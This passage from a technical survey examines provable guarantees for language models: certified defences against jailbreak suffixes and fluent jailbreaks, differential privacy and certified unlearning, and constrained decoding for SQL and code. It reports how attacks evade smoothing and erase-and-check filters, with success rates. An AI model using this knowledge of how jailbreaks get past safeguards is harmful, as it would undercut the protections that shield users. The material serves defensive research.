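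This is a clear improvement, because anyone can measure ε and argue about it. But the definition applies to a single suffix, and the curve is an average over many. Suppose one attack in 20 survives every alteration and the other 19 always fail. The average success rate is 5%, as the organisation assumed, but no number of copies will stop the attack that survives. The fitted numbers also apply only to a particular model and attack. The success rate generally fell more slowly and levelled off higher for fluent jailbreaks, which Kumarappan and Mehrotra attribute to these attacks relying on the prompt's meaning rather than on an exact string.

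The newest "guaranteed" defence still depends on α. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, alter each copy and then repair it, for example by paraphrasing or correcting the spelling, before the chatbot answers. They prove that the vote is safe with probability at least 1 − δ if

α ≥ ½ + √(ln(1/δ) / 2*N*).

For ten copies and a 95% guarantee, α must be at least 0.89. The theorem holds for every attack that meets this condition, but a defender cannot know beforehand whether a new attack will meet it.

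### Certificates that count altered tokens

A safety filter can be certified without assuming anything about how brittle an attack is. Chen and colleagues smooth a detector that scores prompts from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). In one version, the software makes many copies of the prompt, hides each token in each copy with probability β, and averages the detector's scores. As with Huang and colleagues' random deletions, changing *r* tokens can lower the average by at most 1 − β^*r*, so the detector is certain to keep flagging the prompt if the average would still be above its threshold after that drop.

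Chen and colleagues used a related method, which swaps tokens at random, to certify a detector based on GPT-4o against an average of 2.02 changed tokens on AdvBench. A detector based on Llama-3-8B averaged 6.41 when the attacker could change only a padded region at the end of the prompt. Both figures are well below the 20 tokens in a typical machine-generated suffix.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* presents a similar method called "certified semantic smoothing". The software makes copies of the prompt and hides random tokens in the user's part of each, leaving the fixed template unchanged. A model trained to handle the missing tokens labels each copy, and the software uses the majority label. The "semantic" distance is only a count of altered tokens, so the guarantee doesn't cover a paraphrase that changes most of the tokens.

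The reported count also seems wrong. When each copy shows 70% of the user's tokens, the paper gives an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens against one attack. But any one altered token appears in 70% of the copies, so a classifier that reacted to that token alone could switch 70% of the votes. The votes therefore can't certify even one change. The error is in the theorem, which requires the winning label to lead by more than 1 − 2ρ, where ρ is the share of copies that hide every altered token. The proof printed with it gives 2 − 2ρ. For one altered token, ρ is 0.3, so the lead would have to exceed 1.4, which is impossible because a lead can't be greater than 1.

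The defence may still be useful. In tests, it cut the success rate of machine-generated suffixes from 84.2% to 1.2%, and that result doesn't depend on the proof.

### When the harm lies in the meaning of the whole prompt

People also write jailbreaks in ordinary language, with no added string to delete or break. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, audited six defences against such prompts, including erase-and-check and SmoothLLM. They ran 100 single prompts and some longer conversations on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, and collected 13,800 records, including 600 for SmoothLLM and 1,800 for erase-and-check.

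The single prompts succeeded 13.33% of the time on average with no defence, 15.17% with SmoothLLM and 13.16% with erase-and-check. The erase-and-check result was the same whether the method could delete up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt.

These differences are too small to rank the defences. Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without a defence, so the averages depend mostly on the other two. For three models, the measured success rate was higher with erase-and-check than without it. A filter that only blocks prompts can't raise the success rate, so some of the variation must come from chance or from how the runs were set up. In the audit, neither defence gave clear protection against these prompts.

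Both theorems remain true, but Pratap and colleagues call a certificate "silent" when an attack doesn't meet its condition. Changing a tenth of the characters in an ordinary paragraph leaves it readable, so SmoothLLM's copies still contain the same request, and the vote usually gives the same result as the model would without the defence. The erase-and-check inequality still holds for these prompts, but if the filter never flags the prompt on its own, it guarantees only a detection rate of at least zero. Both certificates also treat each prompt separately, so they don't cover requests split into harmless parts across several prompts.

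Lin and colleagues found that erase-and-check sometimes works against attacks that its certificate doesn't cover. The table gives some of their results. Another language model generated the fluent jailbreaks, and the last two columns give the share of ordinary test instructions that the chatbot followed correctly.

| Defence | Suffix attacks succeeding, Vicuna | Fluent attacks succeeding, Vicuna | Fluent attacks succeeding, GPT-3.5 | Instructions followed, Vicuna | Instructions followed, GPT-3.5 |
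|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | 56% | 38.1% | 63.2% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 6% | 8% | 19.3% | 47.2% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 34% | 19.8% | 44.0% |
| Alter, repair and vote | 0% | 20% | 12% | 36.7% | 61.2% |

Erase-and-check stopped nearly all of the fluent attacks on Vicuna, but it also halved the share of ordinary instructions that Vicuna followed. Kumar and colleagues' 97% acceptance rate for harmless prompts would suggest a much smaller loss. Part of the defence's success may come from rejecting many prompts, harmful or not. The models and prompts differed from those in the audit, and the filters may have differed too, which could explain why one study found a large benefit and the other almost none.

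## Differential privacy and certified unlearning: guarantees about training records

The defences in the previous section act on prompts. The guarantees in this section concern a model's training data, because models can repeat parts of it. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee et al., 2022) describes an attack that recovered a person's full name, address and phone number from GPT-2, an early language model. European law gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data, but erasing a file does not change a model already trained on it.

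These guarantees apply to records, which are whatever units of data the designers choose, such as one document or everything one person wrote. Differential privacy limits in advance how much any record can affect the model. Certified unlearning removes the influence of chosen records from a model that has already trained on them.

### Differential privacy

Training usually involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, so the same data can produce many different models. Let *A* be a training procedure, *D* a dataset and *D* − *z* the same dataset without the record *z*. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every dataset, every record and every set *S* of possible models,

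P(*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ *e*^ε · P(*A*(*D* − *z*) ∈ *S*) + δ,

and the same holds with the two datasets swapped. The number ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities. With ε = 0.1, the factor *e*^ε is about 1.105, and with ε = 1 it is about 2.72. The number δ is a small extra allowance, often around one in 100,000. The usual way to get this property is to limit how far any one example can move the model in each training step, and then add enough random noise to hide the movement.

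Since *S* can be any set of models, the bound also applies to anything people do with the model afterwards. For example, it covers the probability that the model, when asked, states a certain fact in German, in cipher or as a riddle. For the chatbot with the password "walnut", the ideal was for every reply to be equally likely whichever password the chatbot held. Differential privacy approximates this ideal, with a training record in place of the password.

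The guarantee strongly protects a secret that appears in a single record. Suppose one record contains a card number, and a model trained without that record would produce the number with a probability of one in a trillion. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 1/100,000, a model trained with the record produces the number with a probability of at most about one in 100,000, and nearly all of that bound comes from δ.

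### Certified unlearning by noisy fine-tuning

Let *F* be the records to forget, *R* the records to keep and *U* an unlearning procedure. The procedure is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every set *S*,

P(*U*(*A*(*D*), *R*, *F*) ∈ *S*) ≤ *e*^ε · P(reference ∈ *S*) + δ,

and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. The reference is a random model whose training never used *F*. Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds*, set out two common choices. The obvious one is a model retrained from scratch on *R*. The alternative is to train on *R* and then run the unlearning procedure on the result, with nothing to forget. The alternative is useful when training involves no chance, because retraining then gives exactly one model, and a procedure that adds noise can't match it.

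Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, mainly use the alternative reference. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. Treat the trained model as one long list of numbers, its parameters. If the length of this list (the square root of the sum of the squares) is more than *C*₀, scale the list down to length *C*₀.
2. Take a batch of retained records and compute the gradient, the direction in which the model's error on them rises fastest. If the gradient is longer than *C*₁, scale it down to *C*₁.
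3. Subtract γ times the gradient from the parameters, where γ is a small number called the learning rate. Then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been *T* rounds.
5. Fine-tune the model on the retained records in the ordinary way, without noise, until it works well again.

The proof compares two runs, one that starts from the original model and one that starts from a model trained only on *R*. After step 1, both starting points have a length of at most *C*₀, so they are at most 2*C*₀ apart. Each round can push them at most 2γ*C*₁ further apart, since neither gradient is longer than *C*₁. The noise therefore has to hide a total gap of at most 2(*C*₀ + γ*C*₁*T*). Independent noise over *T* rounds builds up in proportion to √*T*, and the theorem shows that this much is enough:

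σ√*T* = (3/ε) · √(log(1/δ)) · (*C*₀ + γ*C*₁*T*).

Step 5 can't undo the guarantee, because it never touches the forgotten records.

With *C*₀ = 20, *C*₁ = 10, γ = 0.01, ε = 1 and δ = 1/100,000, the formula requires the least noise at 200 rounds, where σ is about 29. The simplest certified method, which adds all the noise at once, would require a σ of about 194. Even 29 is a lot, since noise of that size is added to every parameter and the whole parameter vector has a length of at most 20. In practice, Koloskova and colleagues use a tighter calculation that requires less noise.

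The theorem holds for any network and any original training method. Earlier certified methods required the error to vary smoothly with the parameters, and often to have a single minimum, which rules out most neural networks. The new method still needs access to the retained data and a correct list of the records to forget.

Koloskova and colleagues tested the algorithm on networks with about 4,000 and 20,000 parameters, forgetting a random tenth of the data. On CIFAR-10, the larger network regained 50% accuracy after 23 passes through the data, compared with 30 for retraining from scratch. They also applied the algorithm to the last layers of a bigger network whose other layers were trained on public data. This network reached 60% accuracy on CIFAR-100 after 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining. Training with differential privacy from the start never exceeded 20% on that task, even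 with a much weaker guarantee (ε = 50), because its noise has to hide all the forgotten records at once.

In one run they plot, the 30 noisy rounds cut accuracy almost to zero, and ordinary fine-tuning then overtook retraining within about one pass. They take this as a sign that useful information survived. But that run used a variant of the algorithm that also shrinks the parameters. Its settings halve the old values in every round, so after 30 rounds they are about a billionth of their original size. The quick recovery may come more from a good starting point than from anything left over from the original model.

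A model can have this kind of certificate and still be useless. For example, a procedure that discards the model and returns random numbers satisfies the definition with ε = 0, because its output can't depend on the forgotten records. Usefulness needs a separate test, as it does for the filter that flags every prompt.

Some records take less noise to forget than others. When Benarroch and colleagues adjusted the noise to the record being deleted, the amount needed for the same guarantee varied about tenfold. Their proofs cover only models far simpler than chatbots. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, note that researchers developed nearly all of these methods for classifiers and similar models, and that the methods don't carry over directly to generative AI. Koloskova and colleagues expect very large numbers of parameters to be a problem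 for their own method because it adds noise to every parameter.

### What a guarantee relative to a reference allows

Suppose a company deletes every record in which a person states a certain fact, and a certificate holds with ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ. If the reference model states the fact with probability 0.4 when asked, the unlearned model may state it with probability up to about 0.44 (0.4 × e^0.1).

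The inequality also holds in the other direction, so the unlearned model must output the fact with probability at least 0.4/1.105, or about 0.36. Suppressing the fact entirely would violate the certificate. The definition requires the unlearned model to approximate one trained without the records, so if that model outputs the fact, the unlearned model must do so at a similar rate.

The guarantee covers meaning in the sense that it bounds the probability of any statement in any wording. That bound is relative to the reference, not absolute, so a safety claim must also assume that the reference is safe. Whether it is depends on what else is in the training data.

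### Text that survives its own deletion

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, built such references and looked at what they still produced. They trained language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They took the first 50 tokens of every training document, gave the model 25 of them and checked whether it produced the other 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did this for 151,598 sequences.

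They deleted those sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch. An exact filter removed only complete 50-token copies, while the strictest filter removed any 50-token stretch that shared even five tokens in a row with one of the sequences. After exact filtering, which deleted about 0.05% of the training data, the model still reproduced up to 40% of the deleted sequences word for word. The strictest filter lowered this to about 1% but deleted about 31% of the data.

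This was full retraining, which unlearning methods are meant to approximate, so even a perfect certificate, with ε and δ both zero, would allow all of these completions.

Most of the deleted text that models could still reproduce was mundane. One genealogy website used the same paragraph for thousands of family names, so models could reconstruct it from other pages after the page about the McSweeneys was deleted. Liu and colleagues checked a few of the reproduced passages at random and found near-copies of every one. After the strictest filter, more of the remaining passages were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case of a model producing a deleted passage without having seen something similar. This is reassuring for a private sentence that exists in one place, but less so for anything that other people have copied or quoted.

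The 40% is also a share of the sequences that the first model had memorised, so it doesn't mean that a model can reproduce 40% of arbitrary deleted text.

Liu and colleagues then tried to teach models a text without showing them a long run of its tokens. They chose three passages of about 1,000 characters that were too recent for the models to have seen, including part of a newspaper article about the sprinter Noah Lyles. They fine-tuned models on as many as 2,000 altered copies of each passage. Some copies contained short chunks of the passage surrounded by random tokens. Others had tokens replaced at regular intervals, or letters switched at random between upper and lower case.

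Training on chunks of 25 tokens mostly failed. Replacing tokens worked very well, and even a model with half a billion parameters could complete a passage after training on copies in which every second token was random. Switching the case of letters also generally worked. A person can easily read "THIS Is A stRing", but it splits into different tokens from "This is a string", so a search for matching tokens misses it.

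This experiment used deliberately constructed copies, but the result still matters for deletion. A company that finds records by matching runs of tokens would leave all these copies in the retained data. It would then be certifying that its model is close to one that had learned the passage.

### Private information in other people's records

Even finding every copy of a record may not protect a secret that several people have discussed. In an example from Brown and colleagues, Alice texts Bob that she is getting a divorce. Bob asks about custody of her children, and later tells Charlie the news. If a record is one message, deleting Alice's message leaves two others that reveal the divorce. If a record is everything Alice wrote, Bob's messages remain. If it is every conversation Alice took part in, the one between Bob and Charlie remains. In each case, differential privacy compares the model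 with one that could still have learned about the divorce from Bob's messages.

The person whose information needs protection may not have contributed any data. Brown and colleagues found an email in which an employee of Enron, an American energy company, gave a colleague his wife's social security number. A guarantee covering everything she wrote would not cover this email, because her husband wrote it.

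Differential privacy also covers groups of records, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the group grows. For *k* records, ε becomes *k*ε. If ε is 0.1 per person and 20 people mention a secret, the group's ε is 2 and the factor *e*^ε is about 7.4, so a 1% chance of revealing the secret could become 7.4%, before counting δ. Information can stay secret even when hundreds of people share it. More than 300 journalists, for example, worked in confidence on the Panama Papers, a leak of financial documents. For 300 people, the factor is over ten trillion, so the bound no longer limits the chance of revealing the secret.

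These are upper limits, and Brown and colleagues note that the real leakage is often much lower. But a designer who counts on the leakage being lower is relying on tests or experience, since the theorem no longer gives a useful number.

Ideally, a guarantee would protect each secret, so that the model would be almost the same whether or not the data revealed Alice's divorce in any form. Applying such a guarantee would require someone to identify every message that reveals the divorce, including Bob's question about custody. Differential privacy is attractive largely because it avoids such judgements by covering any record, whatever the record says.

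Sometimes a secret is confined to a single record. A medical database may have one row for each patient that includes the diagnosis, and a person's search history usually contains only that person's searches. Brown and colleagues accept that the guarantee is meaningful in these cases. For language in general, they conclude that developers should train only on text that its authors intended for the public. This rule is much stricter than allowing any publicly accessible text, which can include leaked emails and private details posted out of malice.

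### Facts that follow from other facts

A secret can also survive when no remaining record states it. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, by Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), gives the example of a model that should forget that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. Suppose it still knows that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross. Anyone who asks for those two facts can work out the third. (Wyatt might be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage, but a good guess can be damaging enough.)

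Wu and colleagues call a fact *deeply unlearned* if nobody can use a given set of rules to deduce it from the facts the model retains. For example, to forget Wyatt's relationship to Camila, the model also has to forget either Camila's marriage to Wyatt's father or who Wyatt's father is. A set of facts to forget is *minimal* if it contains no unnecessary facts, and there is often more than one such set.

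They tested this on an invented family network of 100 people, with 400 facts about relationships, 300 about birthplaces, birth years and jobs, and 48 rules of deduction. They fine-tuned four language models on the facts, then applied four unlearning methods to 55 target facts, one at a time. *Recall* is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, calculated for the minimal set it came closest to removing. *Accuracy* is the share of the other facts that the model still knew.

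No method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy. The best result came from Llama2-7b with gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the text it should forget. When recall was at least 0.8, accuracy averaged 0.77, so in forgetting one fact about one family, the model also lost nearly a quarter of everything else it had learned about these people. Even a recall of 0.8 can leave a way to deduce the target. Removing only the target was much easier, and gradient ascent did it with little loss of other knowledge.

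None of these methods is certified, so the experiment doesn't show a certified method failing. But a certificate wouldn't have helped. If each fact is a record and the company deletes only the one about Camila's child, the reference model learns the other two from the retained data, so a certified procedure has to keep them.

### Defining forgetting by what the model knows

Two definitions from 2026 drop the reference and directly require the knowledge to be gone. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts a fact as forgotten only if no question in a varied set reveals it. For example, one topic is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. A direct question asks how many seconds after lift-off Challenger broke apart. A reverse question asks which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off. An indirect question asks, without naming the shuttle, how long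 into the flight the January 1986 disaster happened. Each question comes in 15 wordings, and a language model judges the answers.

The table gives the percentage of 25 Challenger facts that a small Llama model still revealed. The methods trained on an older collection of questions for the first three columns of results, and on Peleg and colleagues' collection for the last column.

| Method | Direct questions | Direct and indirect | All types | All types, new training questions |
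|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| RMU | 4% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| NPO | 16% | 28% | 96% | 12% |
| GradDiff | 0% | 12% | 16% | 4% |
| JensUn | 0% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| JensUn++ | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |

RMU, which scrambles the model's internal representation of a topic, looked nearly perfect on direct questions but failed completely on the full set of questions. Peleg and colleagues' JensUn++, which teaches the model to refuse, did best. Better training questions helped every method that had room to improve except RMU.

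Unlearning can also remove more than intended. Peleg and colleagues asked the models which letter is the first to repeat in the word "Challenger". After training on the older questions, the models gave a wrong answer or gibberish under every method shown except JensUn++, because they had learned to avoid the word itself.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, give a more formal definition. They measure the model's confidence in each fact and define the strength of a chain of reasoning as the lowest confidence among its facts. A model has deeply unlearned a target fact if its confidence in the target and the strength of every chain that supports it are at or below a threshold γ. For example, a model might infer that Ron and Ginny Weasley, from the Harry Potter books, are siblings because Arthur is the father of both. If its confidence is 0.9 that Arthur is Ron's father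 and 0.3 that he is Ginny's, the chain has a strength of 0.3 and meets the condition when γ is 0.5.

The method searches the model for chains of supporting facts, partly by reading its internal layers for names that don't appear in its answers. It then weights each fact by the model's confidence in it and finds the set with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every chain. This should preserve more unrelated knowledge than deleting every supporting fact.

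Both definitions set an absolute standard, which certified unlearning lacks. A model that states the fact 44% of the time doesn't pass just because a retrained model would do the same. But the definitions give up the claim about every event. Peleg and colleagues' test covers only the questions on their list, and Wang and colleagues' definition covers only the chains found by their search, which they say may miss some. Several chains that are each below the threshold could also add up to strong evidence. Both approaches also rely on a language model to judge whether an answer reveals the fact or whether a chain supports it.

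### Cheap unlearning depends on the order of training

For large language models, developers mostly use methods that need less computation but provide no certificate. Many of these are *local*, meaning that they use only gradients computed on the data to forget. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, asked whether such methods can at least match a retrained model's predictions. Developers usually train a model in stages, and the order of the stages affects the result, but a local method has no information about that order.

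Yu and colleagues prove that if two linear models with more parameters than they need are trained on the same data in different orders, gradient ascent makes the gap between their predictions on new data grow exponentially. Suppose their errors on the example to forget are 0.1 and 0.2. Gradient ascent increases an error in proportion to its size, so if each step adds 10%, the errors after 50 steps are about 11.7 and 23.5. The gap between them has grown from 0.1 to about 11.7, so the two models can't both be close to the same retrained model.

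The problem remains in the linear case even if retraining follows each model's own order, as one could argue it should. There would then be two targets instead of one, but they stay a fixed distance apart while the unlearned models keep separating, so eventually the models cannot both be close to their targets.

They also ran experiments on Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Each model went through the same four training stages, but the position of the data to be unlearned varied from first to last. After identical unlearning, the change in accuracy on school mathematics problems varied by over 20% between orders. Unlearning was nearly always slowest when the data had come last. The objection about separate targets is stronger here, since unlearning ran only briefly and models retrained in different orders would differ too.

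A smaller experiment tested whether unlearning one wording also suppresses another. For each of 40 unsafe requests, Yu and colleagues wrote two compliant answers, worded differently, and one refusal. They trained a Llama model with about 3 billion parameters on all three answers, in all six possible orders, and then used gradient ascent to unlearn one of the compliant phrasings. Only that phrasing became less likely in four of the orders, while both compliant phrasings fell below the refusal in the other two. So whether the method removed a string or something closer to a meaning depended on the order of training, which the person doing the unlearning may not know.

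Yu and colleagues exclude certified methods from their claim, along with any method that uses retained data. Noisy fine-tuning avoids the problem by training on the retained data and adding enough noise to hide the model's starting parameters. This takes extra computing time and temporarily lowers accuracy.

### Removal, suppression and the right to deletion

Bogen and colleagues argue that people use "unlearning" for two goals. One is *removal*, which means that certain data no longer influence the model's parameters, and the other is *suppression*, which means that certain content doesn't appear in its outputs. Achieving one doesn't achieve the other.

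Removing data from a model's training set can fail to suppress related outputs, because models generalise. In one example, a developer retrains a model without a certain person's data. A user then gives the model that person's age and address, and it infers the person's health from what it learned about similar people. In another example, developers trained the image generator CommonCanvas only on pictures with permissive licences. It can still draw Mickey Mouse, because some of those pictures were personal photographs in which he appears.

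Suppression leaves the data in place and may even require the company to keep them. A filter that stops a chatbot from writing "walnut" has to store that word, and a filter that hides someone's medical history needs some way to recognise it.

Whether a certificate about records is the right guarantee depends on what the person asking for deletion wants. For someone who wants the world to stop learning about their divorce, the certificate guarantees too little, because they need the information suppressed in the model's outputs. But people also object to a company using their data without permission, whatever the model outputs. Bogen and colleagues point out that suppressing outputs may be irrelevant to a complaint about consent. It may also not matter if the model can still draw conclusions about the person from data the company had permission to use.

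Certified unlearning fits a request like that very well. The person asked the company to stop using certain records, and the theorem bounds how far the model can differ from one that never used them. Almost no linking assumption is needed, because the harm itself concerns records.

The law doesn't clearly favour either goal. How the European right to erasure applies to trained models is still disputed. In a 2019 case about Google, the European Union's Court of Justice required the company to hide certain search results in member states but not necessarily to delete the underlying data, a remedy closer to suppression. Regulators in California treat some inferences about a person as that person's own information, so removing the original records might not be enough there.

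Even when a deletion request is purely about records, someone has to decide which records it covers. If a woman asks a company to delete her photographs, the company has to decide whether to include family pictures with other people in them and pictures where she is walking past in the background. The theorem applies to whichever set the company chooses.

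## Constrained decoding: guarantees about the form of an output

Constrained decoding controls which tokens the software may pick while a model writes. It leaves the model's parameters alone, unlike certified unlearning, which changes them but still lets the model write anything the remaining data support. Developers mostly use constrained decoding to get output that another program can run, such as a database query or a call to a tool. The filter that kept "walnut" out of a chatbot's replies was a simple case, and a similar filter can block passages copied from a protected text.

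### Completable text

A *constraint* is a rule that every finished text either satisfies or breaks. An unfinished text is *completable* if it can be continued into a finished text that satisfies the constraint. Before each step, the decoder gives zero probability to every token that would leave the text uncompletable.

Suppose a database has a table called "sales", with columns "amount" and "emp_id", and a table called "employees", with columns "emp_id" and "department". The constraint allows only queries of the form "SELECT column FROM table;", where the table contains the column. If each word is one token, a run might go like this:

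| Text so far | Tokens the decoder allows | Token picked |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | SELECT | SELECT |
| SELECT | amount, emp_id, department | department |
| SELECT department | FROM | FROM |
| SELECT department FROM | employees | employees |
| SELECT department FROM employees | ; | ; |

At the first step the model may have ranked "DELETE" highest, but no permitted query starts that way. At the fourth step the decoder blocks "sales", which has no "department" column. At the second step it would have blocked any column that neither table contains, because no later choice of table could have made the query valid. The "walnut" filter never had to look ahead like this, since a text without the word can always end where it is.

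The proof is again by induction. The empty text is completable, each permitted token keeps the text completable, and the decoder lets the text end only when it satisfies the constraint.

Nagy and colleagues call the program that tests for completability a *monitor*. A monitor is *sound* if every text it accepts is completable, and *complete* if it accepts every completable text. For the decoder as a whole, soundness means that every finished output satisfies the constraint, and completeness means that every text satisfying the constraint has some chance of being the output. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a decoder can be sound by never returning anything or complete by blocking nothing.

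A decoder that checks the finished text before returning it can be sound even when its monitor isn't. An unsound monitor then only wastes time on dead ends. An incomplete monitor is worse because it blocks good outputs. Neither soundness nor completeness guarantees that a run will finish.

### What a SELECT-only grammar leaves open

In SQL, the usual language for databases, SELECT reads data, while other commands change or delete them. A grammar that permits only SELECT statements therefore proves that no generated query will change the database, whatever the user typed. (Some databases let a SELECT call functions that write data, so the grammar has to exclude those too.)

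This proves nothing about whose data the query reads. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sales analyst who asks which departments have the highest average sales revenue per employee. The natural query matches the sales table to the employees table by "emp_id" and averages the amounts for each department. It is a valid SELECT and answers the question, but it breaks the company's access rules because the analyst is allowed to read only the sales table.

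A richer constraint would catch this. Fei and colleagues describe a query by the set of (table, column, operation) triples it uses, which here are:

- (employees, emp_id, SELECT)
- (employees, department, SELECT)
- (sales, emp_id, SELECT)
- (sales, amount, SELECT)

Each role's policy is also a set of triples. A query complies if all its triples are in the policy, and this one fails because the first two aren't in the analyst's policy.

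Unlike the SELECT-only grammar, a checker for the richer constraint needs the user's identity, their role and that role's policy. It also needs the database layout, because "emp_id" is allowed in one table and forbidden in the other.

A decoder with this constraint should also be allowed to refuse. If it can only output permitted queries, it may answer the analyst with the average of all sales, which is permitted but not what they asked for.

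Fei and colleagues found that putting the policy in the prompt instead doesn't reliably prevent forbidden queries. Models sometimes applied the rules correctly in their reasoning and then wrote a query that broke them. Fei and colleagues want the database itself to keep enforcing permissions. According to *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025), current systems for turning questions into SQL already assume that it does.

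Even the richer constraint applies to columns, not to what a reader can learn from them. If a policy hides "salary" but permits "hourly_wage" and "hours_worked", anyone who reads $30 and 1,800 hours can work out that the salary is $54,000. Fei and colleagues exclude this kind of inference from their benchmark.

### *ChopChop*: checking every program that could follow

Grammars can't express many of the properties that programmers care about, such as whether a variable exists before a line uses it. Nagy and colleagues' system, ChopChop, lets a user add such properties. It decides whether an unfinished program is completable in three steps:

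1. It works out how the text so far could be read. In "1+2", the 2 may be complete or the start of a longer number.
2. It builds a description of every program that could follow. There are infinitely many, but a finite description with loops can cover them, much as "a sum is a number, or a sum plus a number" covers all sums.
3. It applies *pruners*, functions written by the user that remove programs breaking a rule, and checks whether any program is left.

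No method can do this exactly for every property, so some pruners are approximate. The pruner for types in TypeScript, a programming language, keeps every correctly typed program but also some incorrectly typed ones.

Nagy and colleagues tested ChopChop on two tasks with three fairly small models. In the first, a model had to rewrite a short program as an equivalent one. The software started from the original and applied rules such as "*a* + *b* can become *b* + *a*" to build a set of equivalent programs, and the decoder allowed only those. In the second, the model had to write a TypeScript function that compiled. They ran 10 problems of the first kind and 72 of the second at five temperatures, which control how randomly the decoder picks tokens. The table gives the number of successful runs.

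| Task | Model | No constraint | Grammar only | ChopChop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent program (50 runs) | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 0 | 1 | 45 |
| Equivalent program (50 runs) | CodeLlama-7B | 13 | 23 | 41 |
| Equivalent program (50 runs) | CodeLlama-13B | 13 | 15 | 38 |
| TypeScript that compiles (360 runs) | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 214 | 126 | 274 |
| TypeScript that compiles (360 runs) | CodeLlama-7B | 308 | 289 | 339 |
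| TypeScript that compiles (360 runs) | CodeLlama-13B | 259 | 236 | 319 |

For TypeScript, the grammar alone gave worse results than no constraint, probably because it covered only part of the language and blocked programs that would have compiled. In the other task, the grammar was too loose. One model wrote "Here is an equivalent refactored version of the program using explicit variable", and the grammar accepted this as a program because in that small language a row of words is a series of function calls. ChopChop rejects it because a program full of undefined names can't be equivalent to the original.

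The checks added roughly 50 to 560 milliseconds per token, while CodeLlama-13B takes about 81 milliseconds to produce a token on the same hardware.

A model may be unable to finish a partial program even when a valid completion exists. In one example, a model declared a variable as constant and later tried to change it. ChopChop would allow the declaration and block the change, but by then the code the model has written depends on making that change. Nagy and colleagues report that models in this position tend to add blank space, comments or useless code, sometimes until time runs out.

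### *AGDecode*: asking a solver about unfinished code

Some properties depend on the values a program computes. For example, in the C lines `int *x = malloc(sizeof(int));` and `*x = 16 / num;`, the second line writes to an invalid address if the memory allocation in the first fails, and it divides by zero if `num` is 0. Later code cannot repair either fault, so a decoder that forbids them has to block the second line unless earlier code has ruled out both cases.

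*AGDecode* handles such properties by attaching facts to each part of a program, such as its type or what is known about its value, together with rules that connect them. Unwritten parts become holes, which the rules still constrain. The software translates the facts and rules into logical formulas, then uses a general-purpose solver to check whether the holes can be filled in a way that avoids the forbidden faults. ChopChop's method is poorly suited to these properties because its description of possible programs would need a separate symbol for every combination of values.

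The proofs assume that the solver always returns an answer, but real solvers sometimes run out of time. The designers offer two ways to handle this. In conservative mode, the decoder blocks any token the solver can't check in time, which keeps the guarantee but excludes some good programs. In speculative mode, it accepts the token, though a later check may not confirm everything written so far.

The experiments used speculative mode on 77 programming tasks with CodeLlama-13B. The rules forbade using a null pointer, dividing by zero and reading a variable before giving it a value. Depending on the temperature, 21.7% to 25.4% of checks reached the five-second limit. The solver rejected bad tokens in a median of one or two milliseconds, but took a median of 1.1 to 2.0 seconds to confirm good ones.

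*AGDecode* gives examples of the system's effectiveness but no success rate. In one example, the model began a function by checking that its array existed. When the researchers deleted that line, the decoder blocked the opening bracket the model later needed to read the array. The system cannot go back and replace a faulty token when a late check fails. It also has no model of the computer's memory, so it can't establish memory safety in general. People have to write the rules by hand, which the paper describes as complex and very prone to error.

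### Why this works better for code than for prose

A programming language's definition specifies what each program does, so a constraint that is "semantic" in the programmers' sense can use the same meaning that determines how a computer runs the program.

The rewriting rules serve the same purpose as the synonym lists in certificates for text classifiers. But in Nagy and colleagues' small language, *a* + *b* can replace *b* + *a* everywhere, whereas "urge" can replace "recommend" only in some sentences. The researchers checked 600 outputs from the runs without ChopChop and found only eight that someone might call equivalent but that couldn't be proved so with the rules. Nobody has a comparable set of rules for English, or a procedure that decides whether a riddle gives away a password.

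For code, a gap remains between what a program does and what someone wanted. *Projectional Decoding* (2026) defines the semantics of software to include its "intended properties", but a person still has to supply those. The equivalence task avoids this problem because the original program fully specifies the intended behavior. Types specify much less of it. For example, one TypeScript task is to find the next perfect square after a given number, but a function that always returns 7 would have the right type and count as a success.

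Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, measured that gap by running tests on the finished programs. They used an earlier decoder for TypeScript types, which did even better than ChopChop at producing code that compiles. On a standard set of 159 problems, at the lowest temperature, Qwen-2.5-32B passed the tests 82.3% of the time without the constraint and 72.3% with it. At the highest temperature, the constraint raised the share of CodeLlama-34B's programs that compiled from 85.5% to 92.0%, but 40.8% passed the tests without it and 39.4% with it. Across six models, the constraint never significantly improved the test results.

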